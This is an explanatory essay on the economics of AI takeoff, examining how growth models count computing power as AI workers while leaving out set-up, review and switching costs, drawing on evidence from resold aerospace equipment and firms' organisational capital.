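# What it costs, besides computing power, to put AI to work on a task

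## How computing power is counted as labour

In the economics of artificial intelligence, takeoff is the period in which AI goes from doing a modest share of economic tasks to doing nearly all of them. Economists and forecasters who model takeoff usually treat computing power as a source of labour, so more chips mean more AI workers and more output. Under this approach, a data centre that can run a thousand AI accountants today can run a thousand AI claims handlers for an insurance company tomorrow, and the switch costs nothing, as long as AI can handle claims at all. The insurance company's operations manager would probably expect the switch to be more involved.

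### Tasks and automation

In growth economics, a task is a type of work that produces some output. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, give reviewing a contract and taking a patient's history as examples. They distinguish a task from an instance of it, such as reviewing one particular contract or taking one particular patient's history. Jobs are bundles of tasks. An accountant reconciles bank statements, prepares tax returns and explains the figures to clients, and a machine may take over the reconciliation while the accountant still talks to clients.

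Automating a task moves it from labour to capital, meaning the machines, buildings and software that people make to produce other things. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give the example of farmers, who once tilled the soil by hand, later with an ox and a plough, and now with a tractor guided by satellite. The task stayed the same while capital took over more of it. In their model, a firm gives each task to whichever of the two is cheaper, so people may keep a task that a machine could do. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, likewise point out that people may keep doing a task long after AI becomes able to do it, because the AI costs more. Korinek and Jones's group also allow for AI taking over a task one instance at a time, so that AI reviews some contracts while people still review others.

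The switch from labour to capital affects growth because the supply of capital can respond to output more readily than the supply of people can. A farm can spend this year's profit on another tractor, but it can't create another adult worker, only hire an existing one. Economists call an input accumulable if reinvesting output increases its stock (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023, *Explosive growth from AI automation*). *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) explains that labour, as the scarcer input, limits output as long as machines need people beside them. Once machines can do the work alone, output can buy more machines, which produce more output. If each machine produces enough in a year to build half of another machine, and the owners reinvest half of what it produces, the stock of machines grows by a quarter every year, before wear and tear, without any additional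 workers.

Such a stock can grow quickly, as OpenAI's use of AI chips shows. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI used the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, a roughly seventeenfold increase in two years.

### From operations per second to workers

AI uses computing power, or compute, in two ways. Developers use training compute to create a model, adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well on large amounts of data. Operators use runtime compute to run the trained model, and they need more of it for each piece of work. Roughly speaking, training determines which tasks AI can do, and runtime compute determines how much of them it does. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, therefore counts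 a task as ready for automation only when a model can perform it and there is enough runtime compute to replace everyone now doing it.

The number of AI workers then follows from a division:

AI workers on a task = runtime compute assigned to the task ÷ runtime compute that one worker equivalent needs

An AI worker equivalent is the amount of AI that does as much of a task as one human worker. Epoch AI's economic model, described in *GATE* (2025), includes this measure under the name "digital workers". *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025), a theoretical study of long-run wages and growth, uses nearly the same measure. It calculates the work done on a task by dividing the compute used by the amount needed to match one unit of human work, then adding the human labour.

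Suppose that one worker equivalent needs 10¹⁵ operations per second, where an operation is a single addition or multiplication. A data centre that performs 10¹⁸ operations per second can then run 10¹⁸ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 1,000 AI workers. The operator can have 1,000 accountants, 1,000 claims handlers, or 600 of one and 400 of the other. If a claims handler needs twice as much compute as an accountant, the data centre can run only 500 claims handlers, so the exchange rate between tasks need not be one to one. The only constraint in this calculation is that the compute assigned to all tasks cannot exceed the data centre's total, regardless of what the chips were doing before.

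The figure of 10¹⁵ operations per second comes from an estimate of how much computation a human brain performs. At that rate, a brain performs about 3 × 10²² operations in a year. At 2023 prices, a dollar bought about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations a year, so Erdil and Besiroglu put the price of an AI worker at about $15,000. They define this price to include only compute and electricity.

Brains are a shaky basis for the count. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, from October 2025, instead uses tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. It estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 was producing about 19 trillion tokens a day and converts them into workers in two ways. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, which gives 80 million workers. Alternatively, GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for software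 tasks that take a person an hour, which gives between 2.4 and 24 million workers. The combined estimate is 7 million, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Dividing OpenAI's runtime compute by the brain figure would have given only about 100,000 workers.

So the divisor is uncertain by a factor of about seventy, even for one company on one date. That uncertainty affects the number of AI workers, but whether the data centre holds a thousand accountants or seventy thousand, the calculation assumes they can all change jobs overnight. The calculation also applies only to tasks that AI can already do. Epoch AI says explicitly that OpenAI could not have taken over the jobs of 7 million employees.

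It is fair to say that chips can move freely between tasks. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces the Chinese developer DeepSeek's account of how it ran its service in February 2025. During the day, all of the service's machines answered users' requests. At night, when demand fell, DeepSeek moved some of them to research and training, then moved them back the next day. Reassigning a chip does not require retraining or relocation, as reassigning a worker can. But DeepSeek owned both operations and had already built the software for each, unlike an insurance company that has never used AI for claims.

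### Three costs outside the division

Before an AI system can handle its first claim at the insurance company, somebody has to connect it to the claims database, write down which payments it may approve, and test it on old cases. The company pays for this set-up once for each task in each place. A second insurer with different software and policies has to pay for much of it again.

People set up an AI system once for a task, but they have to supervise every instance of it. For example, a claims manager reads each letter refusing a payment before it goes to the customer, and rewrites it if the system has misread the policy.

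Another cost is switching delay, the time between deciding to move AI to a new task and getting the first usable work. If the insurer's security staff need six weeks to approve access to medical records, the AI can't process claims that depend on those records during that time, however many chips are available. The chips can keep doing accounts during the delay, so the operator loses the difference between what claims would have earned and what accounts earn.

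Rough arithmetic shows how set-up and checking compare with compute. In Epoch AI's example, an hour of debugging by a software engineer costs between $50 and $100, while GPT-5 does the same task for between $1 and $10. Suppose an engineer who earns $60 an hour spends ten minutes checking the result. That adds $10, as much as the compute at its most expensive. Suppose also that the firm spent $100,000 on set-up and uses the system for 10,000 such tasks, which adds another $10 to each. The total of $21 to $30 is still well below the human price, but compute is at most a third of it, and cheaper chips reduce only that part. If the firm instead moves the system to other work after 1,000 tasks, set-up comes to $100 per task, and the AI costs more than the engineer. The set-up and checking figures are invented, but whatever the real figures are, changing the AI's task more often spreads each set-up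 cost over fewer pieces of work.

Supervision can also cap the number of useful AI workers. If one claims manager can check the output of twenty AI claims handlers, a thousand handlers need fifty managers. A company with only ten managers can use two hundred handlers, and computing power for the other eight hundred doesn't help it. It can't borrow managers from the accounts department, because they aren't trained to check claims. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes how this constraint might tighten. In its full model, the wages of people qualified to verify AI output can rise as such people become scarce. A larger supply of chips would, if anything, worsen the shortage.

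There are reasonable arguments for leaving all this out. New human employees also need training and managers, and nobody subtracts these before counting them as workers. The relevant comparison is with what a person moving into the same task would need, and AI may well need less. Epoch AI's researchers raise the possibility that millions of AI workers could learn on the job and share the results with each other, which no human workforce can do. Training one copy would then serve for all of them. AI might also do its own set-up and check its own work, in which case both would use runtime compute, and the division would be nearly right with a larger divisor to include it. Restrepo assumes something like this, since the AI systems in his model use compute but need no human input, guidance or effort.

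The assumption is easy to defend in a study of where the economy ends up once AI can do everything, but harder to defend for the years of takeoff. In those years AI can by definition do only some of the tasks, and setting up and checking AI may be among the ones it cannot yet do. Even a perfect ability to share lessons would not remove that work for our insurer, because its particular rules and records are of little use anywhere else. A larger divisor also cannot represent a one-time cost, because it makes every AI worker more expensive by the same proportion, whether the worker stays on a task for ten years or ten days.

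### What free movement does for takeoff

The most valuable place for an additional AI worker changes as AI spreads. Jones and Tonetti describe tasks as "weak links", meaning that all of them are necessary and the scarcest one limits total output. An insurer with a thousand AI accountants and a backlog of claims gains almost nothing from one more accountant. If chips can be reassigned without delay or set-up, each new one goes to the claims backlog until it clears, then to whatever is holding up the business next. Restrepo's result that output eventually grows as fast as compute relies on this reallocation, because every essential type of work has to expand together. If each move takes months and requires a new set-up, chips accumulate on tasks where AI is already plentiful, and the growth in chips overstates the growth in useful labour.

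It is not obvious how much this slows growth. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth above 30 per cent a year is possible if an AI worker costs no more than $150,000 × *s*^(10/7), where *s* is the share of output that the economy saves. At $15,000 per worker, a saving rate of about 20 per cent is enough. If set-up added a further $15,000, the required rate would rise to about 32 per cent, which is much higher but hardly prohibitive. They also find that delays of a few years in building up the stock of AI workers reduce the eventual growth rate only slightly.

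A delay of the same length matters more, however, for takeoff speed, which concerns the path to that growth rate. Davidson's median estimate is that about three years pass between AI that could readily automate a fifth of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. A year spent moving AI into each new line of work is a long delay compared with those three years.

The assumption matters most in scenarios where AI speeds up its own development. Seven million AI workers are few compared with the world's working population, which is about a hundred times larger or more, but they far outnumber the staff of the leading AI laboratories, which Epoch AI put at around 10,000 people in 2025. If one laboratory could turn even a tenth of those AI workers into researchers overnight, it would have 70 AI researchers for every person employed at all the leading laboratories combined. These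 AI researchers would all need something to work on and, for now, somebody to check their work.

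## How two takeoff models move AI workers between tasks

Two of the best-known models of takeoff convert computing power into workers by the division described above. They are the Full Takeoff Model, which Davidson developed in 2023 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and Epoch AI's GATE, from 2025. Both have detailed equations for how quickly the world can acquire computing power, but neither has one for what it costs to put that power to work on a new task. Davidson handles that cost in a definition, and GATE leaves it out.

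### Davidson's one-year test

The Full Takeoff Model covers cognitive tasks, meaning anything a person could do remotely or that the brain does in a physical job. This includes a plumber's decision about which pipe to replace, but not the lifting and turning. The model weights each task by its share of what people earned in 2020, so "20 per cent of tasks" means the tasks that brought in 20 per cent of pay.

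Whether AI can do a task depends on the size of the largest training run so far. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson guesses that AI able to do every cognitive task would take 10³⁶ operations to train with 2020 algorithms, and that a run 10,000 times smaller would be enough for a fifth of the tasks. He fills in the thresholds between these two points. Training runs pass one threshold after another as developers spend more and as chips and algorithms improve. AI that already does part of the research speeds this up.

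To take over a task, AI must pass the threshold, and there must also be enough runtime compute to replace the people doing it. Davidson's longer account, the *Takeoff speeds report*, gives the example of email. If people write a billion emails a day, AI has to be able to write more than a billion equally good ones. The former email writers then move to tasks that AI cannot do yet, which makes those tasks harder to take over later. If they become programmers, it takes more AI programmers to replace everyone who programs.

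When Davidson writes that AI can perform a task, he means that AI can "readily" perform it, and his definition of "readily" covers everything that automation requires besides computing power. It must be "profitable to do the engineering and workflow adjustments necessary" for AI to do the task in practice, and organisations must be able to finish this work "within 1 year" if they make it a priority.

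Suppose insurers need eleven months to connect AI to their claims records, rewrite their procedures and check the result. Claims handling passes the model's one-year test, and the model counts as many AI claims handlers as the compute allows, with no deduction for the eleven months of work. If set-up takes thirteen months, claims handling fails the test and the model counts none, however good AI is at claims. Set-up time therefore affects the count only through whether it exceeds a year. The hours that reviewers later spend on each claim matter only if they make the whole change unprofitable. The test also concerns what organisations could do in a year, though many will have other priorities.

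Davidson acknowledges this. He separates the growth of AI's capabilities from the growth of its effects, and says that forecasting the effects would require extra assumptions, including some about the work of integrating AI. His three-year takeoff, from 20 to 100 per cent of cognitive tasks, covers only capabilities. He expects deployment to take about ten years to go from 20 per cent to more than 95 per cent of economic tasks, provided that AI does what people intend.

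The longer figure, ten years, is Davidson's own judgement and does not come from the model's equations. He notes that computers and the internet took decades to have a noticeable effect on growth. He also expects workers and organisations to try to block AI that could displace them, and people to hesitate to hand over important decisions even with good evidence that AI is safe. He is unsure of the estimate, because very capable AI might help to remove some of these obstacles, for instance by persuading regulators with good arguments. He expects much shorter delays in AI research.

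### How slow reorganisation can shorten takeoff

Davidson thinks the difficulty of reorganising work could shorten takeoff, at least as he measures it.

Most office jobs rely on one person knowing the whole context. An AI system that can write a presentation from a neatly formatted plan is of little use until somebody produces plans in that format. Firms typically take decades to split up jobs so that machines can do part of the work. If AI goes from modest capabilities to doing whole jobs within a few years, firms won't have time to split jobs up before they no longer need to, and AI that can do only half of a job will go unused.

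The *Takeoff speeds report* includes a toy example in which partial automation arrives just before full automation. The example has 100 small tasks. Every job needs 90 of them, and no job can use AI until AI can do 80 of its 90. If AI learns the 100 tasks in random order, a typical job can first use AI after AI has learned about 89 of them, and can be fully automated only after AI has learned nearly all 100.

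In the model, obstacles to partial automation narrow the gap between the training run needed to automate 20 per cent of tasks and the one needed to automate all of them. If effective compute, which is compute adjusted for better algorithms, grows about 22-fold a year, a 10,000-fold gap takes three years to cross. If the obstacles shrink the gap to 1,000-fold, it takes two and a quarter years. Takeoff is then shorter because it starts later, and useful AI doesn't arrive any sooner.

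The argument relies on fully capable AI being much easier to install than partly capable AI. That seems right for dividing up the work, because with fully capable AI nobody has to divide it, but less right for access to records, testing and legal approval. An insurer would want all of those before handing over half of its claims handling, and is unlikely to want less before handing over all of it. If these are the slow steps, they delay full automation too, and a short takeoff in capabilities is weak evidence of how soon AI will be doing the work.

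### The planner's free choice in GATE

GATE arranges all work along a continuous range of tasks, from the simplest to the most complex. For each task that AI can do, the number of AI workers is, as before,

N_i = C_i ÷ R_i

where *i* labels the task, C_i is the runtime compute assigned to it, and R_i is the compute that one worker equivalent needs. R_i is larger for more complex tasks. It is larger again for tasks slightly beyond the reach of the biggest training run, which AI can still do by running for longer. But R_i does not depend on what the compute was doing a moment ago, or on how long AI has been doing the task.

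AI workers and people on the same task simply add up. GATE then combines the work done on all tasks into a single quantity of labour, T:

T = [ ∫₀¹ (L_i + N_i)^ρ di ]^(1/ρ), with ρ < 0

Here L_i is the number of people on task *i*, and N_i is zero for any task that AI cannot do yet. ρ is negative (−0.65 by default in GATE), which makes the tasks complements, so extra work on one task adds less and less unless work on the others also increases. If people stay evenly spread over all tasks and AI workers become unlimited in half of them, T rises to only about 2.9 times its original level, because the other half of the work still depends on the same people.

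Suppose AI is capable of the same half of the tasks, but firms have set it up for only a quarter. Unlimited compute would raise T to just under 1.6 times its original level. More chips would not raise it further, since AI workers are already unlimited in the tasks they are set up for.

This second case cannot arise in GATE, where a social planner makes the decisions. A social planner is an imaginary decision-maker, used by economists, who runs the whole economy so as to give people the most valuable consumption over time. The planner chooses every C_i afresh at each moment. The only restrictions are that tasks AI cannot do must get no compute, and that the compute for all tasks and for training together cannot exceed the total.

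Suppose AI can do ten equally demanding tasks and the planner has 1,100 units of runtime compute, so each task gets 110. When AI becomes capable of an eleventh, the planner takes 10 units from each of the ten and gives the new task 100. The new AI workers are fully productive from the start. If tasks differ in difficulty, the planner divides compute so that one more unit would add the same benefit on each. With the default ρ, and no people left on these tasks, each task gets compute in proportion to R_i^0.39, so a task that needs ten times as much compute per worker gets about 2.5 times as much compute and a quarter as many workers.

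Epoch AI's researchers can solve the model more simply because moving compute between tasks costs nothing. Their program searches for the best way to divide each year's output between consumption and investment, and each year's compute between training and use. A formula gives the best assignment of runtime compute to tasks from the current totals, so the program doesn't have to search for it. If moving compute had a cost, last year's assignment would matter too, and the program would have to keep track of it. *GATE* mentions a similar complication for people. If they could move between tasks only gradually, decisions about where they work could no longer be separated from decisions about investing in AI.

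The model advances in one-year steps, so adding a six-week wait for security approval would barely change its results, but adding a large set-up cost or a permanent need for reviewers would have a noticeable effect.

### Frictions on building and on people

GATE does include adjustment costs, the losses that firms incur when they change how much of something they use or where they use it. But it includes them only for changes in how much. For capital other than computing equipment, the formula is

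total spending = I + a × I² ÷ 2K

where I is the capital added in a year, K is the existing stock, and *a* is one year by default. Adding 10 per cent to the stock within a year costs 5 per cent more than the capital itself, and adding 50 per cent costs 25 per cent more. For computing equipment the extra cost climbs more steeply, because chip factories take around two years to build and depend on specialised suppliers.

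Once the chips exist, they can serve any task that AI can do. Ordinary capital is treated as equally flexible, since K is a single total that isn't divided by task. In GATE, building a factory too quickly is expensive, but converting one to another use is free.

GATE has two extreme settings for how people move between tasks. By default, they move at once from tasks that AI has taken over to tasks that it hasn't. In the other setting, each worker is born with the skills for one task and can never leave it. In the example with unlimited AI in half of the tasks, T rises to 2.9 times its original level if people stay where they are, and to 5.8 times if they all move to the other half. AI workers always move freely, and GATE has no setting that restricts them.

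*GATE* describes the effect of people's ability to change tasks on growth as typically modest. In Potlogea and Ho's *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025), annual growth under the default settings can exceed 20 per cent once AI can do 30 per cent of tasks. It exceeds 30 per cent, the usual threshold for "explosive" growth, once AI can do somewhere between 50 and 70 per cent. Potlogea and Ho also ran a more pessimistic version in which people could not change tasks, investors were unsure how far automation would go, and developers captured only part of the benefit of their research. Growth in this version was 12 per cent a year with 40 per cent of tasks automated, and still became explosive around full automation.

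They switched on all three obstacles together, so the results do not show how much of the slowdown came from people being stuck. In these figures, "automated" means that AI can do a task, whether or not anyone uses it for that task. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that critics fault the model for leaving out how technology spreads through the economy.

AI workers that are stuck on their current tasks would matter more than people who are stuck on theirs. As AI becomes capable of more tasks, fewer tasks need people, and once AI can do everything, it hardly matters which tasks people are assigned to. Stuck AI workers would still hold back output at that point, because AI would not yet have reached some of the tasks it could do.

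Free deployment may also help explain why GATE's planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, far more than the $500 billion committed to Stargate, OpenAI's data centre project. Potlogea and Ho suggest several reasons for the difference, including uncertainty and possible regulation, but do not settle on one. An investor who expects customers to spend a year and a lot of money on set-up would presumably buy fewer chips than a planner who can use every chip immediately.

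The economist Ben Golub raises a related objection in a review of GATE that Epoch AI published. He doubts that an economy accumulates digital workers, since each is a running copy of a model that its user can start and stop at will. He thinks it accumulates algorithms, software and specialised physical capital instead. If he is right, how easily AI labour can move between tasks depends partly on how much of the software is useful for only one job. Golub also doubts that a fixed ρ can describe how people and AI work together, because AI that now does routine work for an expert may later supervise the expert.

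### Review and lock-in

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, models programming in AI companies as a similar combination of complementary tasks. Its modellers told a reader that explicitly modelling how people delegate work to AI agents and review it would be more accurate, but that they had not worked out a complete version in time for the launch.

The same could be said of GATE. Adding people's work and AI's work together makes sense if each handles half of the claims. It makes less sense if a manager has to read everything the AI writes, because the AI's work is then of little use without the manager's. Treating review as a separate task that only people can do would represent this better. But under the default setting, everyone whose task AI had taken over could immediately become a qualified reviewer.

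Tritsaris (2025), in *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth*, does add a cost to automation itself. In this model, capital does all tasks up to a frontier *z*, which lies between 0 and 1, and labour does the rest. Automation up to that frontier reduces output by

Φ = γ × z^(η+1) ÷ (η+1)

where γ sets the overall size of the cost and η sets how steeply it rises. The cost represents technological lock-in, the loss of flexibility as more work comes to depend on the machines already in place. Automating one more task adds γ × z^η, which Tritsaris describes as the cost of "reallocating, updating, or scrapping" the task. With the model's baseline values of γ = 0.3 and η = 2, this is 0.075 when capital does half of the tasks and 0.243 when it does 90 per cent of them, over three times as much. Automation stops where the next task would no longer earn back its cost. A higher γ therefore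 means less automation and lower output, with a larger share of that output going to labour. Its effect on wages is ambiguous.

Of the models here, this one comes closest to including a cost for using machines on new tasks. But that cost depends on how much the economy has automated, not on how often it moves its machines. An economy that leaves every machine in place for ten years bears the same cost as an equally automated one that reassigns them all each year. Within the automated range, capital still moves at no cost to wherever it is most useful. Tritsaris also explores values of γ from 0 to 1 without deriving them from what firms have paid.

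### Adding the missing costs

A rough calculation can show how set-up, review and delay would affect the results of such models. Its figures are only illustrative, and estimates of real set-up costs have to come from particular cases, such as training vision systems.

Suppose that a piece of work takes a person one hour and costs $50. AI does it for $1 in compute. A reviewer then spends six minutes on the result, which costs $5, and correcting mistakes costs an average of $5 more. The total is $11, a saving of $39. If the firm spent $390,000 on set-up, it breaks even after

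$390,000 ÷ $39 = 10,000 pieces

A firm with 1,000 pieces a month gets its money back in ten months. A smaller one with 1,000 pieces a year would need ten years, and probably wouldn't bother. So for the same task, Davidson's condition that the change be profitable can hold at one firm and fail at another. Cheaper chips would do little for the smaller firm, because even free compute lowers the break-even point only from 10,000 pieces to 9,750. Halving the set-up cost lowers it to 5,000.

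Set-up costs also discourage firms from moving AI that is already at work. Suppose another task would save $60 a piece instead of $39 but needs its own $390,000 set-up, and the firm has only enough compute for one of the two. Moving the AI gains $21 a piece, so it pays only if the new task lasts for more than about 18,600 pieces, whereas GATE's planner would move the compute for any gain, however small.

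Review limits output as well as adding to its cost. At 0.1 hour per piece, 100 reviewers can check 1,000 pieces an hour. If every piece needs checking, the division that gives the number of AI workers has to become

pieces per hour = the smaller of C_i ÷ R_i and H_i ÷ h_i

where H_i is the number of reviewers and h_i is the time, in hours, that each piece takes them. One AI worker equivalent finishes one piece an hour, so the first thousand are useful and the rest are not, whatever the compute. This is still ten times what the 100 reviewers could produce by doing the work themselves, and a firm might be delighted with it. But if the same people also correct the mistakes, which at these prices takes another six minutes per piece, the limit falls to 500. The firm could raise it by checking only a sample, or by having AI do some of the checking, if it can accept the errors that get through.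 Halving the review time would double the limit, and doubling the number of chips would leave it where it was.

If the share of tasks AI can do rises steadily from 20 to 100 per cent in three years, or about 27 percentage points a year, and deployment follows one year behind, AI will be doing about 73 per cent of tasks when it becomes capable of all of them. Davidson's definition of "readily" allows a one-year delay, so this gap could appear even if every organisation made automation a priority. Firms could narrow the gap by preparing before AI was ready, but they would have to guess what it would need.

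The same delay matters more in a faster takeoff. If the share of tasks AI could do took ten years to rise from 20 to 100 per cent, AI would be doing 92 per cent of tasks at the end of that period, but if the rise took one year, it would still be doing only 20 per cent. Davidson puts the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year at about one in four.

A constant delay postpones deployment without lengthening it. With a one-year delay, deployment starts and finishes a year later than the rise in capability, but still takes three years to go from 20 to 100 per cent. For deployment to take Davidson's ten years instead, the delay would have to be about seven years longer for the late tasks than for the early ones. That could happen if firms left their riskiest and most heavily regulated work until last, or if there were too few engineers to set up so many tasks at once.

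In the 73 per cent case, GATE's formula gives a T of about 7.6 times its original level if there are unlimited AI workers on those tasks and people cannot leave their old ones. If everyone moved to the remaining tasks, T would be about 29 times its original level. In either case, more chips could not raise T further until somebody had set AI up for the next task.

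## What it costs to move ordinary capital: the closed aerospace plants

Many models unrelated to AI share GATE's assumption that ordinary capital can change uses at no cost. In the simplest growth models, if people want fewer aircraft and more bread, riveting machines in effect become ovens. Most real machines suit one kind of work, and economists call capital specific when it is worth much less in any other use. AI labour could be unusually mobile even if moving it to a new task costs something, as long as that cost is smaller than the loss from moving ordinary capital such as a milling machine.

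### Growing a stock and moving it

Models that include friction usually use the adjustment cost that GATE applies to ordinary capital, *a* × I² ÷ 2K, where I is a year's purchases and K is the existing stock. If *a* is one year, a firm with $100 million of equipment that buys another $20 million within a year pays an extra 20² ÷ 200 = $2 million, which might go on training, disruption and hurried installation. If the firm buys half this year and half next year, the extra cost is a little under $1 million, and if it spreads the purchases over many years, the extra cost is close to zero. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) uses costs of this kind to explain why a firm can't copy a competitor's equipment overnight without paying heavily.

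That formula gives the cost of building up a stock of capital, but it misses the cost of moving capital between firms. When an aircraft maker sells a lathe to a bicycle maker, the economy's total K stays the same, so I is zero and the formula gives a cost of zero. The formula still understates the cost when applied to the aircraft maker alone, with sales counted as negative investment. Selling $20 million of equipment then costs $2 million, just as buying it would, and the firm gets $18 million back, far more than real aircraft makers got.

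### What the machines sold for

In *Displaced Capital*, Ramey and Shapiro (2001) followed the equipment from three large aerospace plants in southern California that shut or wound down in the 1990s. American defence purchases of aerospace equipment more than tripled between 1977 and 1988, then fell back to their 1977 level by 1995. The plants sold over 20,000 lots, from milling machines to cafeteria chairs, to more than 1,000 buyers for a total of $18.7 million.

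Plant closures are better evidence than ordinary second-hand sales. A firm that sells a single used machine may be getting rid of a bad one, and buyers who suspect this will pay less. These plants sold all their equipment, and they closed because the Cold War had ended, not because the machines were poor.

For 127 of the more valuable lots from one plant, Ramey and Shapiro knew what the firm had originally paid and when. They converted each price into the money of the auction year and estimated how much value the equipment had lost through age. They then compared what remained with the sale price. Leaving out a small constant and a further discount for rebuilt machines, their equations are

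sale price = (1 − d) × R

R = P × e^−(0.090 × age − 0.0013 × age²)

P is the original price in auction-year money, R is the replacement cost after allowing for age, and *d* is the discount that age does not explain. For a ten-year-old machine tool with a P of $100,000, R is about $46,000. The estimated *d* for machine tools is 63 per cent, so the tool sells for about $19,000 when the constant is included. Age accounts for $54,000 of the loss, and the firm loses the other $27,000 by having to sell.

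| Equipment | Lots | Discount beyond age |
|---|---|---|
| Forklifts and loaders | 6 | 42% |
| Machine tools | 99 | 63% |
| Instruments | 7 | 63% |
| Miscellaneous | 8 | 69% |
| Profilers | 7 | 84% |

Across all these lots, the plant received 28 cents for each dollar of age-adjusted replacement cost. The discount was largest for the most specialised machines. Profilers, which cut large sections of wing or fuselage and can be 75 feet long or more, have little use outside aerospace. One profiler that had cost $5 million new sold for $2,500 at auction. Some of the groups are very small, and the forklift discount could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 67 per cent, but even 67 per cent is well below the discount for profilers.

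Ramey and Shapiro explain the losses by describing a machine as a bundle of features, only some of which are useful to the next owner. An aerospace firm sold a wind tunnel that could produce winds of up to 270 mph. Its new owner rented it out for $900 an hour to customers such as bicycle helmet designers and architects. The tunnel still worked perfectly well, but most of these customers needed only low speeds, so few would pay for the top speed.

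### Who bought them, and how long it took

Aerospace firms bought 24 per cent of the equipment by value, about thirty times their share of the country's equipment purchases. They paid around 40 per cent more than outsiders for comparable items. The premium was about 100 per cent for nearly new machine tools and disappeared for machines over thirty years old. Even so, three-quarters of the equipment left the industry and over a third left California, so industry-specific capital can move if the owner accepts the price outsiders will pay.

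Finding the right buyer takes time. The plant with the detailed records belonged to a cash-rich firm, which spent four months selling equipment through private negotiation before auctioning the rest in about a week. Aerospace firms accounted for two-thirds of the private sales by value, but only a tenth of auction sales across all three plants. Equipment sold privately fetched about 55 per cent more than comparable equipment at auction, partly because more of it went to aerospace firms. The owner of a second plant, which was heavily in debt, went straight to auction and sold less than 5 per cent of the plant's equipment within the industry.

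The sales were quick compared with the years of decline and waiting before them. At the first plant, production and employment fell by about 75 per cent over four years before the owner decided to close, and the equipment sales began some thirteen months after that decision. The machines were underused for most of this time. During an earlier slump, one of the plants ran at very low levels for almost a decade without selling its equipment. That may have been sensible, because a firm that gets 28 cents on the dollar for a machine and has to pay full price to replace it has good reason to wait for orders to return.

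It is hard to tell how far these figures apply to other industries. The slump in aerospace lowered prices because the firms that valued the machines most were selling too, but it would hardly have mattered if the machines had been equally useful in every industry. An auction expert told Ramey and Shapiro that aerospace equipment rated ten out of ten for how easily it sold to other industries, while steel equipment rated two, so losses in other industries could be larger. The seller's loss also excludes what buyers paid for transport, reinstallation and the auctioneer's premium, which was usually 10 per cent. But some buyers presumably got a bargain, and their gain offsets part of the seller's loss.

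Used airliners held their value much better. At Ramey and Shapiro's request, the economist Todd Pulvino ran a similar calculation on 391 aircraft that airlines sold between 1978 and 1991. After accounting for age, the discount was about 3 per cent, statistically indistinguishable from zero. This may be because the airliners went on carrying passengers or freight, or because the industry was growing. The comparison can't separate the two explanations, but it shows that selling used equipment need not be expensive when the equipment keeps doing the same work.

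### The workers who left

The same closures also give an estimate of the cost of moving workers. Ramey and Shapiro cite a 1996 study by the research organisation RAND, which used unemployment insurance records to follow Californian aerospace workers from 1989 to 1994. Workers who left their firm and had a job in California in every later quarter earned on average 4 to 5 per cent less than before. One in four of them earned at least 15 per cent less.

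A machine's price reflects everything the owner expects it to earn, so the closest equivalent for a worker is a lasting change in pay. By that measure, the workers lost around a twentieth of their value and the machines lost almost three-quarters. The workers' loss is underestimated because the figure leaves out people who spent long periods without work. The records also did not cover workers who left the state. Ramey and Shapiro think it unlikely that the missing workers did badly enough to bring the average loss close to that on machines.

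Workers probably cost less to move than machines because much of what they know is useful elsewhere. A machinist who has never made a bicycle can still read a drawing, and an employer can explain the rest. AI labour therefore has two quite different standards to meet, since it could be far more mobile than a profiler and still less mobile than the machinist who operated it.

### What firms built around their computers

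An office computer is more like a forklift than a profiler, since almost any firm can use one, but what a firm builds around it is harder to move to another firm. Cummins (2005), in *A New Approach to the Valuation of Intangible Capital*, compares the computer makers Dell and Hewlett-Packard, which owned similar equipment. The equipment was worth more at Dell because Dell had organised its business around selling made-to-order machines directly to customers. Hewlett-Packard could buy the same equipment but not Dell's organisation. Cummins defines organisational capital as the difference in value between installed and uninstalled information technology. Tambe and Hitt (2021), in *Digital Capital and Superstar Firms*, likewise describe the investments that make such technology useful as typically specific to one firm.

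Since company accounts rarely list these investments, economists have tried to infer them from share prices. If investors value a firm at what its assets would cost to replace, an extra dollar of computers should go with an extra dollar of market value. Hitt, Yang and Brynjolfsson (2002), in *Intangible Assets*, found that it went with far more. Their highest estimate was $11.80, with a standard error of about $4, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from $4 to $20. One interpretation is that investors were paying for the computers together with the training, new procedures and reorganisation that had accompanied them.

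Adjustment costs of the size in the earlier example cannot explain such a gap. When that firm expands its equipment by 20 per cent in a year, the last dollar of equipment costs an extra *a* × I ÷ K = 20 cents to install, so an installed dollar should be worth $1.20. For an installed dollar to be worth $10, *a* would have to be 45 years instead of one.

Cummins disputes the inference. Share prices can be wrong, and investors can hardly put an accurate price on assets that firms do not report. By the share-price method, the intangible assets of the internet company Yahoo! were worth over $100 billion in 2000 and less than a third of that in 2003. Causation may also run the other way, if firms that are doing well for other reasons buy more computers. His most telling objection is that the high value of computers barely changed when the researchers added a direct measure of how firms were organised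 to an earlier version of the study. It should have dropped if it reflected organisation.

Cummins replaced share prices with financial analysts' profit forecasts and used a statistical method designed to handle reverse causation. The estimated return on organisational capital was still sizeable, but it was imprecise and considerably smaller than in earlier studies. The ten-to-one ratio is therefore a poor basis for forecasting what firms will spend on installing AI, though the true figure is unlikely to be zero.

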